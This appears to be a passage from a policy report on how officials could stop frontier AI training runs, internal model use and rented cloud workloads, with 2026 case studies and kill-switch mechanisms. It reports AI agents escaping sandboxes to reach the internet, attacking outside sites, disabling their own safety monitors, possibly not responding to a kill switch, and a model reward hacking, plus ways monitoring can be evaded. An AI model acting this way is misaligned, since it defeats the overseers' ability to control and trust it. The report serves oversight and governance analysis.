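The same command halts a run whether the aim is to pause it or to terminate it. A paused run can resume within an hour or so if the machines are still free. The checkpoint does not decay during a pause, but after a few weeks resuming may take longer because the developer has probably given the machines to other work.

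A developer can also discard only the most recent part of a run. Anthropic did this in February 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During RL training of its Mythos Preview model, staff noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by fooling the scorer instead of doing the task. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when no task had mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed. An official could order the same kind of rollback if the concern were about something the model had learned recently, although only the developer could say when the model had learned it.

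A rollback requires an old enough checkpoint. A run that saved a checkpoint every 8 minutes would produce more than 2 PB of them a day, so developers keep the latest few and a small selection of older ones, and software deletes the rest. This deletion continues unless someone turns it off, so an order meant to preserve evidence has to suspend it explicitly.

In September 2026, OpenAI terminated a training run after one of its agents got around the company's internet restrictions during a training task. It said it would not resume training that model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided this even though the scoring had correctly penalized the behavior. The company also paused its other frontier runs but intended to restart them. On the day, an official would see idle machines and checkpoints still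 on the disks in both cases.

### What else has to stop in RL training

Only some of the machines in an RL run adjust weights. The run needs several systems, often on different servers:

- Trainers update the weights, as in pre-training.
- Model copies run inference to produce attempts at tasks. They often use more accelerators than the trainers do.
- Task environments are the sealed computers, websites or code repositories in which the model acts. Many run on ordinary servers without accelerators.
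- Graders, which may be programs or other models, score the attempts.
- A coordinator hands out tasks and sends new weights to the model copies.

In many RL systems, the trainers and the copies of the model that work on tasks do not wait for one another. If an engineer stopped only the trainers, the model would stop learning, but the copies could keep working with the last weights they had received. In the incidents of 2026, the danger came from agents acting in their environments, so stopping only the trainers would not have ended it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

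A sensible sequence would be to cut the environments off from any outside network, stop handing out tasks, shut down the model copies, and save the trainers' state last. Some tasks take an agent hours, and the usual checkpoint does not include the state of the thousands of simulated computers on which unfinished attempts are running. The engineers can wait for these attempts to end, which might use up much of a 24-hour deadline, or cancel them and lose that work. Canceling is safer if concern about the agents prompted the order.

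The run that OpenAI terminated in September shows that a halt can be slow even when everyone involved works for the same company. In August OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company expected the run to stop automatically on 20 September, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Business Standard reports that the agent had meanwhile found a way to reach an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, and had sent it 18 questions after a successful test.

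Two and a half hours is still short compared with the 24 hours in the test case. The delay seems to have come from both the failed automatic stop and uncertainty about the decision. A written order would settle whether to stop the run, but engineers would still have to find every part of the run.

### When one campus drops out

If the cloud provider in the test case suspended its campus while the leased campus kept operating, the effect on the training run would depend on how closely the two campuses worked together.

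If the campuses exchanged gradients at every step, the run on the leased campus would stall, time out and fail, as it would after any other breakdown. The developer could then restart from a checkpoint on the remaining 50,000 accelerators at roughly half the speed, so a run with 30 days left would need about 60. Software like Meta's, which lets healthy groups continue without the failed ones, could prevent the stall. If each campus worked alone for an hour between exchanges, the leased one might finish its hour before detecting that the other had stopped.

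The leased campus would almost certainly have what it needed to continue. Each site normally holds complete copies of the model, because splitting one copy between distant sites would require far more traffic than exchanging gradients. If the leased campus had no full checkpoint, it would have to obtain one before the provider cut the connection. Transferring 12 TB takes about 12 minutes at 130 gigabits a second, or about 13 hours at 2 gigabits a second.

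Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. When a run is spread out this way, an order that reaches only one site slows it but does not stop it, unless the remaining sites are too small to be useful.

### The pauses of 2026

The best available evidence on how a frontier training halt works comes from the several times developers have paused their own training in 2026. OpenAI described its summer pauses in the August post and in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported which work continued. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* includes the company's account of how the September pause ended.

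| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued | What resumption required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and customer products | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| OpenAI, the same summer | Its largest planned RL run | Longer, until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
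| Anthropic, after its own incidents | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | Other RL environments | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI, after 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Until 1 October | Work on less capable models | Repairs, attacks by its own agents to test them, and no internet access |

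All these pauses were selective. OpenAI restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly in the summer, then decided workload by workload what could restart. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. OpenAI said that a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to restart on 18 August, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Anthropic reported on 31 August that most of its RL training had resumed, while some environments awaited manual review and others an updated classifier.

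Pausing only selected runs lets a developer keep its accelerators busy with work it considers safe. In the test case, two idle weeks would cost about $67 million, but much less if the machines did other work. Selective pauses are harder for outside officials to detect. If smaller runs take over a paused run's accelerators, the campus may draw about as much power as before, and a substation meter may not show that anything has stopped. A stop order should specify whether the accelerators must stand idle or may do other work. If other work is allowed, someone has to inspect the jobs.

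The summer pauses concerned RL training, and Anthropic's account of its pauses does not mention a halt to pre-training. OpenAI's September announcement covered "all other training" of its most capable models, which taken literally would include pre-training, but its statement on resuming mentions only RL training and internal inference. These pauses are therefore better evidence about stopping RL runs, which have more parts and cause more trouble, than about stopping the large synchronized runs that a stop order might target. Stopping a synchronized run is probably easier, for the reasons above, though no developer has publicly described doing it for safety reasons at this scale.

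Anthropic also took a step short of a pause. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. A freeze like this restricts what the model learns from while letting training continue, so it would suit a government worried about the quality of training rather than the existence of the run. But it requires detailed knowledge of the environments, which only the developer has.

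The September pause was the broadest. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. OpenAI both set this condition and judged when it had been met. To test its defenses, it had teams of its agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded at first, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training with internet access blocked.

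The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had themselves found several weaknesses during an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

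OpenAI has since made a halt part of its ordinary procedure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Such reviews could help officials, because withholding an approval that the company already requires is less disruptive than interrupting a job in progress. So far the company conducts the reviews itself, and no law gives an agency a role in them.

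OpenAI counts the September pause as 11 days, from the incident on 20 September to 1 October, but the wider pause may have lasted as little as six days. On 20 September the company stopped only the affected run. It decided on the wider pause afterward and announced it on 25 September. The public learned that the pause was over on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then, the most capable models had been back in training for three weeks.

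## Stopping internal use of a model that is already trained

Halting a training run does not affect models the developer has already trained, which may be doing much of the company's work. In internal deployment, staff ask a model questions and have it write code. Agents that run on the model conduct experiments, look for security flaws and grade other models' work, often for hours without a person approving each step. Of the two House bills, only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers a model that the company uses only internally.

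### Why use is harder to stop than training

Barnett considers inference much harder to restrain than training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A terabyte of weights just fits into the memory of one server with eight recent accelerators. At the test case's 1.4 kW per accelerator, that server would draw about 11 kW, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, while the training run draws 140 MW.

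Internal use at a large developer needs far more than one server, but far fewer than training does. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at a time. If one eight-accelerator server could serve 100 agents, which is only a guess, the agents would need 300 servers. Those servers would hold 2,400 accelerators, 2.4 percent of the number in the test case, and draw about 3.4 MW. A developer could fit them into almost any site with spare capacity, and a meter at the substation would not reveal them.

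A developer runs many identical copies of a popular model, and software sends each request to whichever copy is free. One server may answer a customer, an employee and an agent within the same second, so switching it off would cut off all of them. To end internal use without affecting customers, an order would have to make the developer refuse requests that come from inside the company. Employees could still use the model through ordinary customer accounts, unless the order covered all company work, however employees accessed the model.

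Only a developer's staff know whether it has stopped using a model internally, whereas customers notice within minutes when a public model disappears. Barnett sees two ways to monitor inference, either by looking for prohibited kinds of work or by verifying that chips run only approved models. If the model were dangerous enough, either method would have to cover even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. He is considering rival states that do not trust one another. A government dealing with one domestic company has an easier task because it can demand a list of the model's copies and question the people who run them.

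### What a halt would cost the developer

Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A halt would reduce the company's output by less than 80 percent, because writing code is only part of the work and engineers can still do it themselves. They could also go back to an older model if the order allowed it.

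As a rough illustration, if the developer in the test case employed 2,000 engineers and researchers at $1 million a year each, and losing the agents halved their output, the loss would be about $4 million per working day. That is close to the $4.8 million a day that idle accelerators would cost. The estimate leaves out the harm of falling behind competitors whose agents kept working, which the developer would probably fear most.

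OpenAI's partial pause over the summer gives some idea of the disruption. After the Hugging Face breach, the company paused some of its internal inference and rebuilt its research environments, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". About a month later, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, takes computing equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitors.

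Much of the monitoring of AI agents is itself inference, done by models that read what other models do. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. An order to stop all internal inference would therefore switch off those monitors along with the agents. A safer order would name the uses that must stop and let the monitors run at least until the last agent has finished.

### Accounts, sessions, servers and credentials

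A developer has four main ways to end internal use, and each leaves something running.

| Means | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing staff access | New requests through the company's usual tools | Agents already at work, and researchers who can load the weights themselves |
| Ending agent sessions | The agent's next action | Programs that the agent has started, including other agents |
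| Draining the servers | All use of the copies on those servers, including customers' use | Copies on other servers |
| Revoking credentials | The agent's access to code, data and other systems | The model itself, and any account that nobody has listed |

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a description of the task, the model replies with an action, and the program carries out the action and sends back the result. The model computes only when it receives a request, so an engineer can end a session either by killing the program or by refusing its next request. Refusing is usually more reliable, because a company may have hundreds of agent programs but only a few systems that run the model. Neither method stops what the agent has already started, so an experiment it launched on 500 accelerators will run to the end unless someone finds and cancels it.

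To drain a server, engineers stop sending it new requests, let it finish the ones in progress and unload the weights from its memory. This usually takes minutes. Someone with access to the stored weights could load them again almost as quickly.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent into other systems. They matter most if the agent has copied itself or its work to a place where the company cannot refuse its requests. An agent often works under the account of the employee who started it, so the company cannot cut off one without the other. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, security specialists recommend giving each agent its own identity with permissions only for its task. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that can block the credentials of a single session, an agent or a whole company account. An agent can still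 keep some access after its account is closed, because some tokens remain valid until they expire.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury wants companies to have effective shutdown capabilities, but she objects to treating the Hugging Face breach as proof that AI needs "a big off switch". In Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*, she argues that this lets the industry avoid the structural problem of agents receiving tools and credentials they do not need. Giving agents fewer credentials would also make a stop order quicker to carry out, since engineers would have fewer to revoke.

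In the test case, the engineers would probably start by refusing all requests from internal agents, which would take effect everywhere at once and would not affect customers. They would then cancel the jobs agents had started, revoke the agents' credentials and search the logs for copies they had missed. Refusing requests might take less than an hour, and the search could easily take the rest of the 24 hours. The engineers could not rely on the agents' own reports, because OpenAI's coding agents have in several cases turned off or weakened their monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

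### How long it took OpenAI

The best-documented halt to internal use took place at OpenAI in the first half of 2026. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI limited and monitored internal access, and it paused use when the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered.

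OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. Staff checked the monitor by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

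OpenAI first made the withdrawal public on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), several weeks after it had restored limited access to the model. This was about the easiest case possible, with one model, few users and a company that wanted to stop. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. A stop order would need a stricter arrangement in which someone else decides when the pause ends, because it interrupts the user's own work.

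On the day that account appeared, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents were taking part in a test of cyber capabilities and some 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were not working for OpenAI's staff, so this was not internal deployment in the usual sense, but the company faced the same problem of stopping its own model on its own machines.

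OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, but it did not know where the intrusion came from and could not stop the agents at their source. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. During that week, even officials with full legal authority would not have known which company to serve with an order.

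OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios. That is plausible, but designing a monitor that would have caught a known incident is easier than designing one that will catch the next. Outsiders can learn of a breach much later. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, a government agency, that its agents had breached one of the agency's statistics portals, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

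In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about an agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop did not work, according to Tom's Hardware's September report. Nothing in that report suggests that the agent received a command and disobeyed it. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, makes the incident sound more like a refusal, saying that the agent "failed to respond" to a kill switch and needed manual intervention. Better testing could fix a faulty stop mechanism, but an agent that resisted shutdown would be a much harder problem.

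### Shutdown by software

OpenAI's stated goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", as Axios reported in September. On 9 November it introduced a system that partly meets this goal. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room cuts off a research job's access to a model. Control Room gives each job an identification number when it starts. The job sends this number with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a person or an automatic monitor has terminated the job, the engine refuses the request. Termination can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engines keep recent permissions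 in a cache to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

The company put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes constantly, while requests to models pass through a few fairly uniform systems. Its customer-facing servers are more centralized and already had tools for taking a model down. A developer may therefore find it easier to withdraw a model from the public than from its own researchers.

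The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide how to respond, and in July OpenAI took days to notice. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that a research program may keep running after Control Room has cut off its model output. OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or responded to a false alarm.

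OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job only if the copy of the model serving that job checks for permission. OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A stop order would probably name a model, but Control Room terminates jobs, so staff would first have to find every job that used the model. Still, a register of jobs with a log of refused requests would be far better evidence that internal use had ended than a letter from the company's lawyers. The developer keeps that register, so officials would need access to it and a way to check that it was complete.

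An automatic stop also depends on the detector that triggers it. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, on 40 simulated attacks with ten trials each. The monitor missed 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten, according to Axios. Newer monitors may do better. A stop order takes effect whether or not a monitor has detected an attack.

Control Room resembles what Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls a circuit breaker, an automatic stop that is set up in advance and easy to reset, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, in which the danger ends once something breaks the chain of events. Against a system that works to undermine human control, he recommends measures that people authorize and escalate step by step. He also warns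 that lifting the containment before removing the threat only restores the earlier conditions. So, for an order against internal use, the conditions for resuming matter as much as the speed of the stop, because a company that ends its agents' sessions and later restarts the same model with the same permissions has only delayed the danger.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's incident study measured how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. In roughly 80 percent of its 1,213 incidents, no one stopped the system.

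The gap in the agentic systems was usually technical rather than legal. Similarly, in September OpenAI had all the authority it needed over its own run, but the automatic stop failed.

However, the study is weak evidence for any estimate about internal use. The 80 percent figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop a system, because a prompt stop can prevent the harm that would have been recorded, and reports may omit stops that did happen. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents, but both could misread a report in the same way. Public records also contain few internal incidents, since companies choose which ones to disclose. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving their models, many times the number in Perez's whole sample.

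### The shutdown mechanism as a target

Perez points out that a stop can fail because nobody uses it when they should or because someone uses it when they should not. The main security objection to kill-switch laws concerns the second kind of failure. If the law required every developer to build a mechanism that could shut down its models, attackers would have a reason to seize it. A hostile state or criminal group could use it to cut off the companies and public services that depend on a model, or threaten to do so for ransom. A July 2026 op-ed in the Washington Examiner made the most extreme version of this claim in its title, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

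Systems that a company builds for one government can also interest other governments, and telephone networks offer a precedent. A 1994 US law requires carriers to build in a way for the authorities to intercept calls. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several carriers and copied information, including material that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

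One reply is that an attacker would gain less from a stolen stop command than from a stolen wiretap. Triggering a shutdown would cause an outage but would not give them the weights or anyone's data, and the developer could restart the model after regaining control. The outage could still do serious harm if hospitals or banks relied on the model.

The risk also depends on who controls the shutdown command. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to halt their systems, but their own engineers, not officials, would operate the mechanism. At least one large developer, OpenAI, has already built such a mechanism, called Control Room, without a mandate. In doing so it accepted some of the risk that critics describe, because if an attacker disabled Control Room, the inference engines would reject research requests until it was working again.

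A single switch for a whole company or industry would be the most attractive target for attackers. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today", and he recommends that each organization control its own agents. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each site where someone could halt it. Separate stops would keep an attacker from shutting down everything at once, but officials would have more mechanisms to check.

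The objection is strong against a switch that a government agency could operate remotely for every public model, but much weaker against a requirement that developers be able to halt internal use. A false shutdown of internal use would idle the developer's own staff and agents but leave customers unaffected.

An attacker or an agent could do more damage by quietly disabling the mechanism than by triggering a false shutdown, because a false shutdown is obvious at once, while a broken stop may go unnoticed until someone needs it, as on 20 September. Regular drills would find the fault earlier. A drill on internal agents interrupts work for a few minutes, whereas a drill on a public model would interrupt service to paying customers.

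## Suspending workloads through the cloud provider

A system like Control Room halts work only when the developer wants it to. If a developer refused to stop its run or its agents, officials could turn to the company that owns the machines. Cloud providers routinely cut off customers who don't pay or who break their rules, and can do so without the customer's help. No provider has publicly done this to a frontier training run.

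### Who rents and who owns

A government can use this route only where the developer rents its computing power. The table lists the main suppliers of five American developers and the dates when the companies announced major agreements or the press reported them.

| Developer | Rents from | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft (since 2019), CoreWeave (March 2025), Oracle (July 2025), Amazon (November 2025) | Little, as far as the public knows |
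| Anthropic | Google (2023, much enlarged in October 2025), Amazon (main training partner since November 2024), Microsoft (November 2025), SpaceXAI (2026) | Little, though it announced custom-built sites in November 2025 |
| Google | Little or nothing for training | Its data centers and TPUs |
| Meta | Google (August 2025), CoreWeave (September 2025) | Most of its capacity |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Oracle (2024), and a financing company for some chips at Colossus 2 (October 2025) | The Colossus sites (from 2024) |

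A developer's cloud providers can change quickly. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, but by the end of that year OpenAI had at least four large suppliers.

Google is its own cloud provider, so an order to the provider would go to the developer itself. The same is largely true of Meta and SpaceXAI, whose outside suppliers could stop only the workloads on rented computing capacity. The financing company behind some of the Colossus 2 chips owns them on paper but does not operate them, so it probably could not switch them off.

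At a rented site, officials also have to send an order to stop the servers to the company that operates them. At Stargate Abilene, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle operates the servers and OpenAI uses them, so the order would have to go to Oracle.

### What a provider can switch off

A provider has several controls, and some of them would leave a training run going:

- Suspending the account locks the customer out of the provider's control panel and normally stops its machines. Providers usually keep the stored data for a while.
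- Cutting a quota lowers the number of machines that a customer may start. Machines already running continue, so a developer with spare servers in its cluster might not notice for days.
- Revoking credentials blocks the keys that the customer's staff and programs use. A job already in memory can keep calculating without a key, but it usually needs one to write a checkpoint to the provider's storage. The run might therefore continue for a few minutes and fail at its next save.
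- Stopping the machines works within minutes. Where customers share hardware, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can end it. Where a customer has whole servers to itself, the provider can cut their power remotely through a small management computer in each one. This clears the servers' memory and often their own disks too.
- Blocking network routes can cut the machines off from the internet, which would contain agents but let training continue. Blocking the routes between the servers would stall a synchronized run almost immediately and leave its state in memory.

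In the test case, the provider would do best to cut internet access, give the developer a few minutes to save, stop the 50,000 accelerators and leave the storage untouched. If the developer refused to save, it would lose only a few minutes of work.

A careless command could do much more harm. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. The fund had backups but still needed more than a week to restore its services.

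*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates cutting off an account as "highly feasible" because providers already do it, but rates cutting off a particular model as impossible unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data. In the test case, the provider can identify the run's accelerators from its allocation records, but it can't tell which of the customer's other servers hold the model behind the internal agents. It could suspend everything, but that would also end the developer's public service if the same account hosted it.

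Suspending everything in a developer's account might still leave some copies of its models running. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to Anthropic's models on machines that Amazon manages, so suspending Anthropic's account would not by itself remove the models from Bedrock. An order meant to end all use of a model would also have to cover the provider's own service.

### From managed services to leased buildings

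How much a provider can do depends on what it sells. In a managed service, the provider runs the training software and can stop a single job. Amazon's SageMaker, for example, gives a job 120 seconds to save its work before ending it. Managed services would make an orderly pause easy, but developers of the largest models generally run their own training software on rented machines.

A cloud provider can stop the machines it rents out without seeing what they are doing. It can do this even if one customer has rented a whole building of its servers, as long as the provider has kept control of the management computers and the network. A large customer may have negotiated for some of that control.

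A landlord that leases out a building for a tenant's own servers is much less able to stop a training run than a cloud provider is. It supplies power, cooling and security, but it has no account to suspend. If it locked the doors, the servers would keep running and the tenant's engineers would keep working remotely. To stop the machines, the landlord would have to go in and shut them down or cut the power, and doing either without a court order might breach the lease.

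The second campus in the test case is of this kind. Officials could identify the kind of campus by asking each company whether its staff could turn off a server with a software command, which a landlord's staff could not do.

### What providers know about the work

Providers collect a lot of data about their customers, mainly to bill them and keep the machines healthy. Heim and colleagues sorted this data by how useful it would be for checking on AI developers:

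| Data | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Partly |
| Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, since the bill depends on it |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each accelerator is | Some providers do | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
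| Code, training data, model design | No, by design | Not applicable |

A provider can therefore learn much more about a workload than an observer at the substation can. It can see which servers exchange data and how steadily the accelerators work, and large pre-training runs have a characteristic pattern of both. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on such measurements identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten model designs a job was using. They warn that researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

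Providers can also estimate how much computing a customer has used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that would check this estimate against allocation logs and billing records. The formula, which comes from Heim and colleagues, is:

operations = peak speed per accelerator × utilization × seconds in use × number of accelerators

After 29 days, the cloud campus in the test case would have performed 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.5 million × 50,000, or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The whole run would just have crossed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶, but the cloud provider's records would show only half of those operations and would not show 10²⁶ until day 58. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of provider records, which do not cover machines owned by other providers or by the customer.

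The result, like an estimate made from outside, is only an upper limit for any single run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could watch the rate of computing as well as the total, which would flag a customer who moves a run between providers before it reaches the threshold.

### Proposals to make providers enforcers

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers much as they use banks, which must verify their customers, keep records and refuse some transactions. Providers would secure the models they host, keep records of computing use, verify what customers tell regulators, and enforce the rules by limiting or refusing service. For example, a provider could withhold a large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government of its training run. Providers could also enforce the rules gradually, starting by reducing a customer's allocation or shutting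 down one workload.

Refusing service at the start is much easier than stopping a run in progress, because no one loses work and the developer has a reason to cooperate. The proposal would therefore give officials their best opportunity to intervene weeks before a crisis. It would help less if the reason for stopping appeared only during training, as it did in the incidents of 2026.

Heim and colleagues also want the rules to cover companies that use their own data centers, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its computing "internal". This would produce records, but in a company such as Google, the division asked to enforce an order and the division resisting it would answer to the same chief executive.

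Such a scheme would need new legal powers. When they wrote, Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to require a provider to stop a foreign customer's training run because of what the model might do later. The existing powers over foreign customers did not cover domestic development. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruption "at the infrastructure layer", which would include cloud providers. A California report of November 2026 proposes that developers plan shutdowns with their providers in advance.

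The Commerce Department had begun the record-keeping part on 29 January 2024, when it proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required providers to collect names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses that customers used, and to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed. It would also have let the department order providers to restrict accounts in certain countries or held by certain foreign persons.

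The rule never took effect, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in 2026. It was based partly on the Biden order that Trump revoked and partly on an older order about foreign hackers.

It would have been little use in the test case anyway, because an American developer's account would normally have been exempt. The text exempts an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, and it defines US persons to include anyone located in the United States.

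The proposal drew objections that would also apply to a domestic version. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, argued that collecting and sharing identity documents would create new privacy risks, attract hackers and make American providers less competitive. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out computing hardware.) These objections are strong against the checks the rule required on every foreign customer, but weaker against checks on the few companies able to rent tens of thousands of accelerators, whose identities are hardly private.

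Privacy would be a greater problem in stopping the use of a model than in stopping its training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training customers are few and commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring those requests reveals what individual people ask.

Export controls do not fill the gap, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, does not read its powers as covering cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses when foreign persons use controlled chips remotely. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The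 Senate version was still awaiting a vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

The sponsors are mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent American chips. But the House text refers to any "foreign person", so BIS might try to apply it to an American developer's foreign employees who work remotely on a cluster. Losing those engineers would slow a run but not stop the machines.

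### Three suspensions

Providers have suspended prominent customers on their own initiative, and the results give some idea of what an order could achieve.

| | Amazon and Parler | Microsoft and Nayara Energy | Microsoft and an Israeli military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 January 2021 | 22 July 2025 | Announced 25 September 2025 |
| Who asked | No government; Amazon faced pressure from staff and the public | No one publicly; Microsoft acted after EU sanctions | No government; Microsoft acted after press reports and staff protests |
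| Notice | About a day | None, according to Nayara | About a week, according to the Guardian |
| What stopped | All hosting | Email, the Teams messaging service and access to data | Certain storage and AI services |
| What the customer did | Returned with another host after five weeks | Moved its email, sued, and regained service in about eight days | Reportedly moved its data weeks before the cutoff |

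Parler was a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler it had failed to remove posts encouraging violence, and suspended its service the next night. Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, noting that the contract allowed immediate suspension for a breach. Amazon preserved Parler's data and offered to help move it.

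Parler needed only ordinary servers, but it was down for five weeks because other companies also refused to work with it. If another large provider had accepted it at once, the outage might have lasted only days. An order to a single cloud provider would have the same weakness, because another provider could take over the run unless officials asked the others not to.

Microsoft cut off services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, four days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff. On 30 July, before the judges had ruled, Microsoft told the Delhi High Court that it had restored the services. The case shows that a provider can act without warning in another country, and that a lawsuit can pressure it to restore service within days.

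In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft has one of the world's largest security teams, but it learned from journalists what this important customer was doing. A review published that May had found no evidence that Microsoft's technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft took seven weeks to act on the reports. It said it had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's content.

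According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first reports. Microsoft left the Israeli military's other services running, which shows that a provider can suspend only some of a customer's services, but the weeks of public investigation gave the customer time to move its data.

All three suspensions were the companies' own decisions. The best-known case of official pressure is from December 2010, when Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks a day after Senator Joseph Lieberman's staff contacted the company. WikiLeaks was publishing secret American diplomatic cables at the time. Amazon denied that the government had prompted its decision. WikiLeaks moved to European hosts almost immediately.

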